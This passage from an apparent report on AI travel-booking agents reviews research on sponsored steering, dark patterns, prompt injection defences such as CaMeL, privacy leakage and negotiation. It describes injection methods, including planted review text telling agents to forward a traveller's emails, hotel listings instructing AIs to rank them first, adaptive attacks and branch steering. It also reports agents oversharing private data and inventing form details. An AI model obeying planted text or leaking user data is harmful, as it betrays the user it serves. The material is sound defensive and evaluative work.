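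These four premises describe the user's position, but the conclusion also needs a moral premise, that those who hold discretionary power over people who depend on them and cannot watch them should have to use it for those people's benefit. The law already accepts this for lawyers and trustees. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts probably would not extend it to AI companies on their own, because agency law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, so they ask for legislation. They would limit the duty to the delegated task and start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it might not cover the Lisbon hotel case at first.

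### Three doubts

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), is the best-known attack on such proposals. Khan and Pozen criticized Jack Balkin's suggestion that companies like Facebook should owe fiduciary duties to their users. The directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, and a company funded by targeted advertising makes money from the behaviour that loyalty to users would forbid. Khan and Pozen concluded that the duty would either be too weak to matter or require a different business model. They also feared it would draw attention away from structural remedies, such as competition law.

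Genasci Smith and colleagues answer the point about shareholders by citing healthcare and finance, where companies owe duties to patients and clients as well as to investors. That seems right, and an agent is a better candidate for the duty than a social network, since its user has given it a definite task. But the objection about business models still stands. A provider that charges a subscription can do without commissions. If most of a provider's income depends on *w* being above zero, however, a strict duty would close the business, and a legislator who did not want that would have to write a weaker one. A legislature can also adopt structural remedies alongside the duty, and Kapoor and colleagues' open models would make breaches easier to detect.

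The analogy with doctors and lawyers may also lead people to rely on agents more than they should. A lawyer has passed examinations, can lose her licence, and works among colleagues who might notice if she cheated a client. Calling an agent's provider a fiduciary adds none of these safeguards, but it may persuade users to stop checking what the agent does. The duty, which is justified by users' dependence on the agent, would then increase that dependence. This is a good argument against using the word "fiduciary" in advertising, and against relying on the duty without some way of auditing *w*. It is a weaker argument against the duty itself, because people already trust these systems. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than people who searched, even when the chatbot was set up to persuade them.

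Others think competition will be enough. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on users having a good experience, which gives it a reason to restrain itself. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to appear, as they did for airfares, and to keep the extra cost of sponsored recommendations close to the cost of a second query, which is a fraction of a cent. They may be right about flights, because a traveller who can see two prices for the same seat will change assistants, and her friends will do the same when she tells them.

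But that kind of pressure works only if the user knows she has lost something. Few of the readers noticed the steering, and they kept their books as often as anyone else. A provider whose agent takes 5 euros' worth of comfort from each traveller would see no drop in bookings, and an honest rival could not easily prove to travellers that it was better. A traveller who switched might also lose the preferences her agent had learned over several years. Maier and colleagues themselves make an exception for harmful products. In all but a few of their payday loan trials, the assistant promoted a lender, and someone in enough trouble to consider a payday loan is in no position to shop around.

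## Keeping a site from redirecting the agent

A hotel or booking platform writes the page that the agent reads, so it can influence the agent without paying the agent's provider. It can do this through an honest offer, the way it presents the options, manipulative design, or prompt injection.

In an *honest offer*, the site gives the agent a true and relevant fact. If a Lisbon hotel cuts its price for three nights from 460 euros to 430, the agent would fail its user by ignoring the new price, and it may well book the hotel.

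A *presentation effect* occurs when the order, position or labelling of the options changes the agent's choice although the facts about them stay the same. The agent fails its user if it is swayed by a presentation that carries no information, such as a list in random order. If the list is sorted by guests' ratings, though, the traveller might want the agent to use the order. An auditor can test for a presentation effect much as for the effect of a commission, by shuffling the results and checking whether the agent still picks the same hotel.

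*Manipulative design*, also known as dark patterns, steers visitors towards a choice they would not otherwise make. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) counts a design as a dark pattern only if it deceives or manipulates, is intended to do so, and is part of the page itself. That excludes clumsy design, ordinary advertising, and outside attacks such as phishing. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance can qualify. The site is to blame for the box, but an agent that buys the insurance has still failed the traveller. If the agent's provider earns nothing from the sale, the failure is one of competence and fits W3C's duty of protection better than its duty of loyalty.

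*Prompt injection* is text in a page or message that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent fails whenever it obeys such text, even if the result suits the user. Suppose an agent books a refundable room because planted text instructed it to, and the traveller would have wanted one. The agent has still failed, because obeying planted text could just as easily have led it to book a room the traveller didn't want.

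### A listing written for AI readers

Suppose a Lisbon hotel discovers that agents now make many of its bookings, and rewrites its listing for them. It adds that the rooms face a courtyard, that the price includes city tax, and that the conference centre is a nine-minute walk away. If this is all true, the traveller benefits, and it doesn't matter that the hotel wrote it for agents. The hotel then rewords the same facts in a style that language models seem to prefer. Finally, it adds a sentence telling AI assistants to rank it above other hotels.

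One way to separate persuasion from interference is to restate each change as a bare fact and ask whether the agent would still respond to it. The courtyard passes, because a quiet room is a reason to book. The instruction to rank the hotel first fails, because the only fact in it is that the hotel wants the booking, which is true of every hotel in Lisbon. The rewording also fails if it changes the choice by itself, though that is mostly the agent's fault. The hotel hasn't lied or given orders, and copywriters have always reworded descriptions to appeal to human readers.

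Whether people can see the text is a less reliable test. A hotel that shows agents a sentence it hides from the traveller is probably acting in bad faith, but many sites also publish prices in a machine-readable form that visitors don't see, and an accurate price is useful wherever it appears. False claims are a separate problem. A hotel that advertises "quiet rooms" above a tram line deceives the agent by giving it a relevant but false reason, without interfering in how the agent weighs reasons.

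Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how much rewriting a product's description changes what a shopping agent buys. They showed an agent eight products on a mock shopping page 200 times, shuffling the positions, and recorded its purchases. They then told a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features, and repeated the trials. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The second model worked from a list of the product's features, so some rewrites may have added useful information that the old description left out.

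### Rows, columns and badges

The same team ran a larger experiment on presentation with these three models, all since superseded. For each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of a page showing two rows of four products. The agent had to choose one product for a typical person. The team randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock labels at random, so hidden differences in quality could not explain a label's effect.

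All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, and Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle. The researchers estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The next table gives estimated selection rates, each after a single change, for a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10 percent of the time.

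| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" | With a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that gives each product a score. A badge adds β to the score, and the price adds γ × ln(price), where γ is negative. A badge therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(β/|γ|). For Claude Sonnet 4 and "Overall Pick", β was 1.06 and γ was −1.62, so the factor was 1.92. If the same weights applied to hotels, a badged room at 432 euros would be as attractive to the agent as an identical unbadged room at 225 euros, both within the traveller's limit. The badge might reflect the platform's honest view of quality or only its commission, and the agent cannot tell which from the label.

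Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced its effect. The effect also persisted when they received the products as a ranked list of data instead of a web page, so the visual layout cannot be the whole cause. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but position still had some effect. These biases can also change without warning. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the row the model favoured moved from the bottom to the top.

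Liu's booking tests, by contrast, found that moving an overpriced option to the top barely changed what models chose. Both findings could hold if presentation matters most when the agent has little other information. Allouah and colleagues' shoppers stated no requirements, whereas Liu's promoted option was plainly a bad deal. The Lisbon traveller has given only a budget, so the layout of a page of similar hotels would considerably influence the agent's choice. It is not clear that she would choose better herself, since people also tend to favour what appears first and Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group.

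### Agents and people on manipulative pages

Cuvin and colleagues compared how often manipulative designs work on agents and on people. They built 600 artificial web tasks, each containing such a design, and collected another 100 from real websites. Six agents attempted every task ten times. The designs worked in 60 to 79 percent of attempts on the artificial sites and 55 to 71 percent on the real ones. With the designs removed from the artificial sites, every agent completed at least 98.7 percent of the tasks, so the tasks were not too hard for them. People fell for the designs 31 percent of the time on the artificial sites and 33 percent on the real ones.

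The agents did worst with obstruction, which makes the option a user wants hard to reach, and with social proof, such as a claim that many other people are buying. Social proof worked on people 18 percent of the time and on the six agents 60 to 94 percent of the time. Larger models and models that reasoned longer were more susceptible. Warnings in the agents' instructions and separate guard models helped only partly and inconsistently.

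In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference. They inserted 123 manipulative designs into 55 live consumer websites and compared five agents with 29 people on tasks drawn from a set of 313. Most of the people did not notice that the researchers had added anything. Both groups avoided pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided fake social proof, guilt-inducing language and forced actions more than 85 percent of the time.

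The studies may disagree about social proof partly because of how Cuvin and colleagues made their artificial tasks. They had an AI agent attempt a first draft of each task and used the result to make a harder version, so they tuned the designs against agents rather than people. This cannot explain the similar gap on real websites, although they used agents to find those examples too. It is therefore unsettled whether agents are more gullible than people overall. The studies agree more about the insurance box. Both people and agents often missed extras that a site had preselected, so delegating the booking gives the traveller little protection from such a box.

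More competent agents do not seem to resist manipulation better. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents in 88 scenarios and found that obstruction worked 52 percent of the time and social engineering 48 percent. Two agents with some of the highest completion rates were the most susceptible, perhaps because a weaker agent often gets stuck before it reaches the trap. The program around the model can help. *Harness Matters* (2026) found that an agent resisted 71 percent of deceptive designs and injections at the planning stage when its planning instructions kept it focused on the user's original goal, compared with 54 percent without that instruction.

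### Whose words carry authority

A human travel agent who reads "Book our suite today!" on a hotel's website knows that the hotel wrote it and has no right to give him orders. He can't tell this from the grammar, because "Call reception if you arrive after ten" is also an imperative, and he should pass that one on to his client. He has to consider who is speaking and what his client has allowed them to decide. If she tells him to take whichever room the hotel recommends, the hotel gains some authority, but only over the choice of room.

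Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the whole problem to language models reading the user's request and the page as one sequence of text. He writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while treating another part only as material to work on. Providers train models to rank instructions by source, but a model applies that ranking while reading the page together with everything else. Training therefore makes the model less likely to obey the page but doesn't rule that out.

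The consequences depend on what the agent can do. It may be able to open the traveller's email and pay with her card, which a hotel reviewer cannot do. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when an outsider tricks it into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. The site's operator may be innocent, since a reviewer or an advertiser can plant the text.

### How often injections succeed

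In Anthropic's browser tests, the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded fell from 49.36 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29 percent against Sonnet 4.6, according to the company's published figures as reported in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026).

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) suggests that low attack success rates can depend on attackers who do not adapt. In this benchmark of seven models and 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31 percent for Sonnet 5, 65 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 percent for the other five. Many of these attacks aimed only to change what the agent told its user. Attacks that aimed to change something in an application succeeded less often, at 8 percent for Sonnet 5 and 29 percent for GPT-5.5.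 These lower rates are less reassuring for a traveller who books whatever her agent recommends, because changing the recommendation is enough to change what she books.

Anthropic's figures and these come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that Sonnet 5 is weaker than Sonnet 4.6. An attacker could get sixty-four attempts even if each traveller's agent visits a page only once, because the same few models serve very many people.

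Some providers add a guard, a second model that screens pages before the agent acts on them. According to *WARD* (2026), many guards also block harmless tutorials and support pages, which contain many instructions. Other agents draft a plan before browsing. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that these agents are still vulnerable if a model reads the page while choosing each click. Willison objects to every kind of filter, arguing that a 99 percent success rate is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent.

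### CaMeL's separation of planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does not rely on a model to recognise whose words carry authority. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the design extends a proposal that Willison made in 2023 for using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

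- The *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees the content that the plan will process.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and answers questions about it. It has no tools, so it cannot click, send or pay.
- The *interpreter*, an ordinary program, carries out the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels against a set of rules before each action.

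The labels are needed because separating the models does not stop an attacker from changing the data a plan uses. In Debenedetti and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who has tampered with the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can cause the quarantined model to return a different address, so the plan would send the document to the wrong person. With labels, the interpreter can trace the address to the notes and ask the user to approve it before sending the document.

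Labels would achieve little in an ordinary agent, where one model reads everything. Any address the model writes might reflect the untrusted text, so a strict rule would block every email, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes. Even in CaMeL, labels that follow only data can miss leaks. If a plan uses a private message to choose which page to open, the choice reveals part of the message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that such labels are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels the branches.

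### The Lisbon booking, step by step

Suppose the agent has functions for searching a booking platform, opening a listing and reserving a room. The booking would then go as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the traveller's request and a description of the functions.
2. It writes a plan to search for hotels, find each one's total price and the quality of its reviews, discard those above 450 euros, book the best of the rest, and report back.
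3. The interpreter runs the search and labels the results as coming from the platform.
4. For each hotel, it gives the listing to the quarantined model, asks for the total price with tax, and accepts only a number. It then asks how good the reviews are and accepts only a score from 1 to 5.
5. It compares the numbers and selects a hotel. That selection inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
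6. Before booking, it checks the rules. One of them might allow the traveller's name and card details to go only to the platform, and only for a price of 450 euros or less.

If one of the reviews contains planted instructions for AI agents to forward the traveller's emails, those instructions may completely fool the quarantined model. The model can still return only a score from 1 to 5, and no step in the plan opens her email.

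The rules are harder to get right than the plan. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. A room's price always comes from the hotel or the platform, so that rule would block every booking unless the traveller trusts data from those sources. A different rule could allow the booking if the price is within the traveller's limit, but the quarantined model might read 430 euros on a page that then charges 520. A payment credential capped at 450 euros would block that charge.

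Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations that somebody also has to write these rules and keep them current. Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about leaving this work to users. When no rule settles a case, the system can ask the traveller, but people who see many of these prompts tend to approve them.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, does some of the checking before the plan runs. It maps every path the plan could take and tests each one against rules about order, such as a rule that the agent must confirm the total before paying. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the fault only when it reached the payment, after reading all the listings. However, the map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

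### The cost in usefulness

The standard test for such systems is AgentDojo, which gives agents simulated tools such as email and a calendar and plants injections in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded in a rerun of CaMeL's released code. But when there were no attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

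The security result in that comparison is more dependable than the usefulness result, because it follows from the design. Usefulness depends on details of the set-up, and the rival team had to adapt the code to run CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one such detail. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out how to read it, but CaMeL's planner writes code for output it will never see. The planner therefore needs a description of the format in advance, which AgentDojo does not provide by default.

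Websites are a harder setting than AgentDojo, where a function called "send email" has one meaning. A click at some point on a screen might log the user in or delete her data, and a planner that cannot see the page has to foresee every cookie banner and missing button. Three successors deal with this in different ways.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a branch for each situation it might meet. The plans averaged 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with 4 branches and 52 lines on AgentDojo. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a system that gives the planner a catalogue, written by hand, of everything it can do on a given website. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner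 see the page itself, but only after software has blanked out reviews, advertisements and other third-party content. To learn what a blanked region contains, the planner asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

| System | Usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance with five attempts per task, 28% with one | 1.9 times as much text processed |
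| Chow and colleagues | 77.8% of tasks completed, against 55.1% for an ordinary browsing agent | 327 seconds per task, against 60 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | About the same as an unprotected agent on ten purpose-built websites | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |

Baya's high score comes partly from its catalogues, since an ordinary agent with access to them completed 66.7 percent of the tasks. On WASP, which tests web agents against injections, 25.5 percent of attacks succeeded against the ordinary browsing agent and none against Baya. Nikolić and colleagues' masking stopped strengthened versions of the same attacks. Separation therefore no longer has to make an agent much less useful, although somebody must prepare each website for it and the user may wait five times as long.

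Masking also depends on knowing which parts of a page come from third parties. The site's owner can mark them, or a model can predict them from the page's structure after software has removed the text. On Booking.com, the model identified most of the right regions but missed about 6 percent of the groups of elements in the comparison. Planted text could reach the planner through any group the model misses.

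A fixed plan can't handle a request whose steps are in untrusted text, such as "do whatever the hotel's email says to complete check-in". An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such tasks in WebArena, a widely used benchmark for web agents. It classified 81 percent of the tasks as doable by an ordinary program and the other 19 percent as also needing a model to interpret text. The Lisbon booking belongs with the 19 percent, because a model has to read the reviews. Real users probably make open-ended requests more often than the benchmark's designers did.

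### False reviews and dishonest sites

All of these systems protect the plan, but a false review can change the booking without changing the plan. Suppose the plan is to book the hotel with the highest average rating within the budget. Hotel A has an average of 4.5, and hotel B has an average of 4.2 from 100 reviews. If B obtains *k* false five-star reviews, its average becomes (420 + 5*k*)/(100 + *k*), which exceeds 4.5 once *k* is greater than 60. The agent then books B, following every step of the plan. The labels correctly record that the ratings came from reviewers, but they don't prevent the booking because the plan calls for a choice based on reviews.

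Separation makes this fraud harder. Against an unprotected agent, one review containing a successful injection might be enough. Nikolić and colleagues have the quarantined model read each review in a separate call, so text planted in one cannot affect how it reads the others, and an attacker needs to control a substantial share of the reviews. Small distortions can still help an attacker. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, adding a tenth of a point to a product's rating raised its chance of selection from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent.

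False information can also determine which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Their plans check for cookie banners and dismiss them, so the agent can end up clicking an advertisement that imitates one. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and consulting a second model. Both defences failed against some attacks, and stricter versions flagged more harmless pages.

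The hotel or platform may itself be dishonest. Chow and colleagues trust the website's operator, and Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest site owner, so neither system claims to protect against a site that deliberately misleads its visitors. A fixed plan still helps against some manipulative design. If the plan has no step for buying an upgrade, a claim that twelve other people are looking at the room cannot add one. But avoiding pre-ticked insurance takes an extra click, which a planner that has never seen the page must include in the plan beforehand.

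A careful person reading hotel B's reviews might have booked it too. An agent can at least compare ratings on several platforms, which few travellers would do for a three-night stay, but that helps only if some of those platforms don't have the false reviews.

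## What the agent reveals and how it bargains

A site can learn about a traveller without planted text by adding a question to its booking form and seeing whether her agent answers. W3C's *Privacy Principles* call the agent's duty here *discretion*, which in practice means passing on only what the task needs. The agent usually has access to much more. An agent that books hotels may be able to open the traveller's email, calendar and past trips, and it decides alone what to type into each field. How the provider uses the same data is a separate question for law and contract.

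### Five facts about one traveller

The same personal fact can be appropriate to share in one setting and not in another. A patient routinely tells her doctor about an illness, but the doctor would wrong her by telling her employer. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the terms on which people in that setting expect the information to be shared). *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to web agents.

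In the Lisbon booking, the agent is the sender and the traveller is the subject. The rest varies from fact to fact:

| Information | Proper recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The hotel she books, and the platform if it takes the booking | To hold the room |
| Dates | Every hotel the agent checks | To quote a price |
| Home address | The hotel she books | Only if an invoice or registration requires it |
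| Health condition | Nobody | The hotel needs only the request for a ground-floor room |
| 450-euro limit | Nobody on the selling side | The agent uses it to decide when to refuse |

The health condition shows why the type of information matters. Asking for a ground-floor room gets her the right room, and the receptionist has no use for the diagnosis. If the hotel then passed her request to an advertiser, the information would be the same, but the flow would be improper because the sender and recipient had changed. The subject matters too. If a friend travelling with her has the condition, the friend told the traveller, not the hotel, and the traveller's consent does not settle whether the agent may repeat it.

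Engineers mostly test agents against a simpler rule, *data minimisation*. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) defines it as using potentially sensitive information only if it is "necessary" to complete the task. The two standards can conflict. The hotel can book a room without knowing that the trip is a honeymoon, but the traveller may be glad for it to know. A site can also make almost any fact necessary by marking a field as required. An agent that follows only the simpler rule would give a hotel her salary if that field were required. To recognise that it should stop and check with her, the agent needs some sense of what hotels normally ask for.

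### What the 450-euro limit is worth to a hotel

Suppose a hotel would accept as little as 310 euros for a room but would normally quote 380. The agent writes that its user can pay up to 450, and the hotel quotes 440. The agent accepts because 440 is within the limit. The needless disclosure has cost the user 60 euros, but because she asked for a room under 450, nothing in the result looks wrong to her.

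The agent has to know its user's limit to know when to walk away, so withholding the limit from it doesn't solve the problem. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000. Her agent needs the higher figure to represent her, but the seller's agent could use it to demand more.

An agent can also reveal the limit without stating it. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), economists see bargaining as a form of price discrimination, in which the seller makes a series of offers to discover what each buyer will pay. A buyer who concedes quickly reveals that price at once. An agent that jumps from 350 to 440 euros reveals nearly as much to the hotel as one that states the limit. On a booking platform, setting the price filter to "up to 450" reveals the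 limit directly. The agent could instead load all the results and discard those above the limit itself, though it would have to read more pages.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether sellers exploit such knowledge. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget and told them not to reveal it unless necessary. Many revealed it anyway when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then fitted their offers to that budget, even when it was above the listed retail price, and buyers accepted without objecting. The stronger models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3, did not overpay in this way.

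Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite effect. Their agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round both sides named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. When neither knew the other's limit, buyers took 40 to 53 percent of the *surplus*, the gap between the two limits. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, buyers took 58 to 70 percent. The buyers, not knowing the seller's limit, opened with ambitious bids, and the informed sellers conceded to them. A hotel running one of the five models tested, unmodified, might therefore gain nothing from learning the traveller's limit. But it has good reason to use something better. Training agents on profit made them stronger bargainers, and a simple pricing rule that quotes just under any stated limit would not have this weakness.

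Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with a copy of the same model on each side. They scored each bargain at price *p* as

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's limit and *c* the seller's cost. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. With a limit of 450 and a cost of 310, a price of 380 scores 1 and a price of 440 scores about 0.27. In one condition the agents learned only whether a price existed that would benefit both, and in another they learned both exact figures. With up to six messages, the exact figures lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. Both sides gained information here, so the scores do not measure what a one-sided leak costs. They do suggest that the cost depends heavily on the model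 at the other end, which the traveller does not choose, and that is a good reason for her agent to keep the number to itself.

### How much web agents disclose

Zharmagambetov and colleagues built 246 tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop and a site where programmers share code. Each task came with a chat or email thread that contained both the information the agent needed and private facts it didn't need, such as a medical appointment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked at least one such fact in 10 percent of tasks, the lowest rate, and GPT-4o mini did so in 46 percent, the highest. Most leaks occurred in long pieces of writing. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, compared with one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An agent filling in a hotel's form is therefore probably more likely to leak private facts in the box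 for special requests than in the fields for dates.

A model's answers about privacy don't reliably predict how it will act. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it could share the irrelevant facts, its answers earned a privacy score of 91.5 percent, but it withheld those facts in only 63.8 percent of tasks. The two Llama models, however, did at least as well in action as in their answers.

Those tests covered the text that agents entered. Roh and colleagues also counted disclosures made through clicks and scrolling, in 1,080 runs on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Their example is a shopper who wants glucose test strips and whose emails mention her divorce. An agent that searches for strips "for recently divorced women" has disclosed the divorce, but so has one that types only "glucose test strips" and then clicks on divorce-party supplies. When GPT-4o operated the browser through a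 program called Browser Use, the researchers counted 905 explicit disclosures on Amazon through clicks and scrolling and 182 through typing. On eBay, the same setup made 58 through typing and 28 through clicks and scrolling, so the balance seems to depend on what a site offers for the agent to click. Software that checks only what an agent types would miss the disclosures made through clicks and scrolling.

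The models in both studies are old, but newer ones also disclose too much when a site encourages them. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on simulated tasks that included a travel booking. One version of the booking form was neutral. The other had the same required fields but described extra details as useful for coordination. The researchers scored each completed booking from 0 to 100, based on how many kinds of unneeded private information the agent submitted and how sensitive that information was. On the neutral form, five models averaged 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6. On the encouraging form, all six averaged between 32 and 60. They also submitted 71 to 100 percent of the available details about other people, such as travelling companions. Some of these averages are based on very few bookings. Gemini 2.5 Flash,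 for example, completed only one in ten.

The encouraging form contained no hidden text and no instruction to leave the task, so a filter for prompt injection would have had little to detect. Cheong and colleagues also studied forms that required information the user had not supplied. Agents often searched the user's other records for it and picked up more private data. In a job application, three models instead invented an email address in every run, which kept the user's records private but made the application useless.

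### Limiting what the agent can reach

The obvious objection to discretion is that an agent with less data is less useful. If it has read about the traveller's bad knee, it can ask for the ground floor without a reminder, and if it knows her last five hotels, it can fill gaps in her request without asking her. People hand over their email and calendars so that they don't have to explain everything again.

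The best reply is to limit access by task instead of withholding data altogether. AirGapAgent, an earlier system that Cheong and colleagues describe, filters the user's data first and lets the agent see only what the current task requires. For the Lisbon booking, that would include the need for a ground-floor room but not the medical letter that explains it. Roh and colleagues tested how such filtering affects usefulness by removing irrelevant facts from their shoppers' prompts. With Browser Use, the share of successful tasks rose in five of six settings, by as much as 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the sixth. Irrelevant details apparently distract agents, besides being something they can leak. With a second program, AutoGen, which already succeeded nearly every time, the success rate hardly changed.

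That evidence is encouraging but has some limitations. The Browser Use results rely on the model's own reports of whether it succeeded. The researchers also decided in advance which facts each task needed, whereas a real filter has to predict this before the agent has seen any hotels. For example, a traveller's allergy to dogs seems irrelevant until the agent finds that the best room is in a hotel that allows them. A workable system would therefore let the agent ask for another fact and explain why it needs it, but the traveller would then face some of the questions they had hoped to avoid.

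Telling an agent to be discreet is easier, but the results vary widely. Zharmagambetov and colleagues used instructions with worked examples to cut leaks to between 6 and 18 percent of tasks, though task completion fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. In a small trial with 13 invented shoppers, Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, and its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent, perhaps because the warning drew attention to that information. When Cheong and colleagues specified which sources the agent could open and which fields it could submit, disclosure persisted in 77 percent of completed tasks, and only 30 percent of tasks succeeded.

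Their results also show that a filter is not enough if the agent can get around it. Users supplied only a short summary, but the agents could still open the accounts and folders that held everything else. Limiting access by task therefore has to include blocking access to these, for example by running the booking in a browser that is not signed in to the traveller's email. Cheong and colleagues propose a further check just before the agent submits a form, which compares each field with what the user authorised and removes anything unauthorised. This eliminated more than 96 percent of unauthorised disclosures without any further loss of completed tasks, but it comes too late for anything the agent has already revealed by searching and clicking.

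None of this protects the 450-euro limit, which is relevant to the task but which the agent must keep to itself. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), each agent writes its reasoning in a private field and its message in a public one, and the other side sees only the message. This helps, but the same model writes both, so the limit can still end up in the message. A stricter design would give the limit only to an ordinary program that rejects any higher price, and would tell the model that talks to the hotel to get the best price it can. The hotel would still learn something about the limit from seeing 460 euros refused and 445 accepted, but much less than if the agent revealed it.

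Keeping the limit from the negotiating model might also get the user a better price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents bargained less when their budgets were larger. Those with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets where agents did best and worst. A traveller who gives her agent a limit of 450 when she expects to pay 380 may therefore pay more, even if the agent never reveals that limit to the hotel.

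### When both sides send an agent

A secret limit is worth 60 euros to the traveller only if her agent can find a good hotel and get a good price from it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, used a simulated market to test whether agents can do this kind of task. Up to 100 agents ordered meals or building work for invented customers, and up to 300 others answered for the businesses. Each customer's agent searched, exchanged messages, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each order by its value to the customer minus its price, and an order had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. When the agents received the three best matches from the market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

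The agents did worse with more choice. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. All of them tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer. These models are no longer current, but any hotel agent with the same habit would tend to book whichever hotel replied first.

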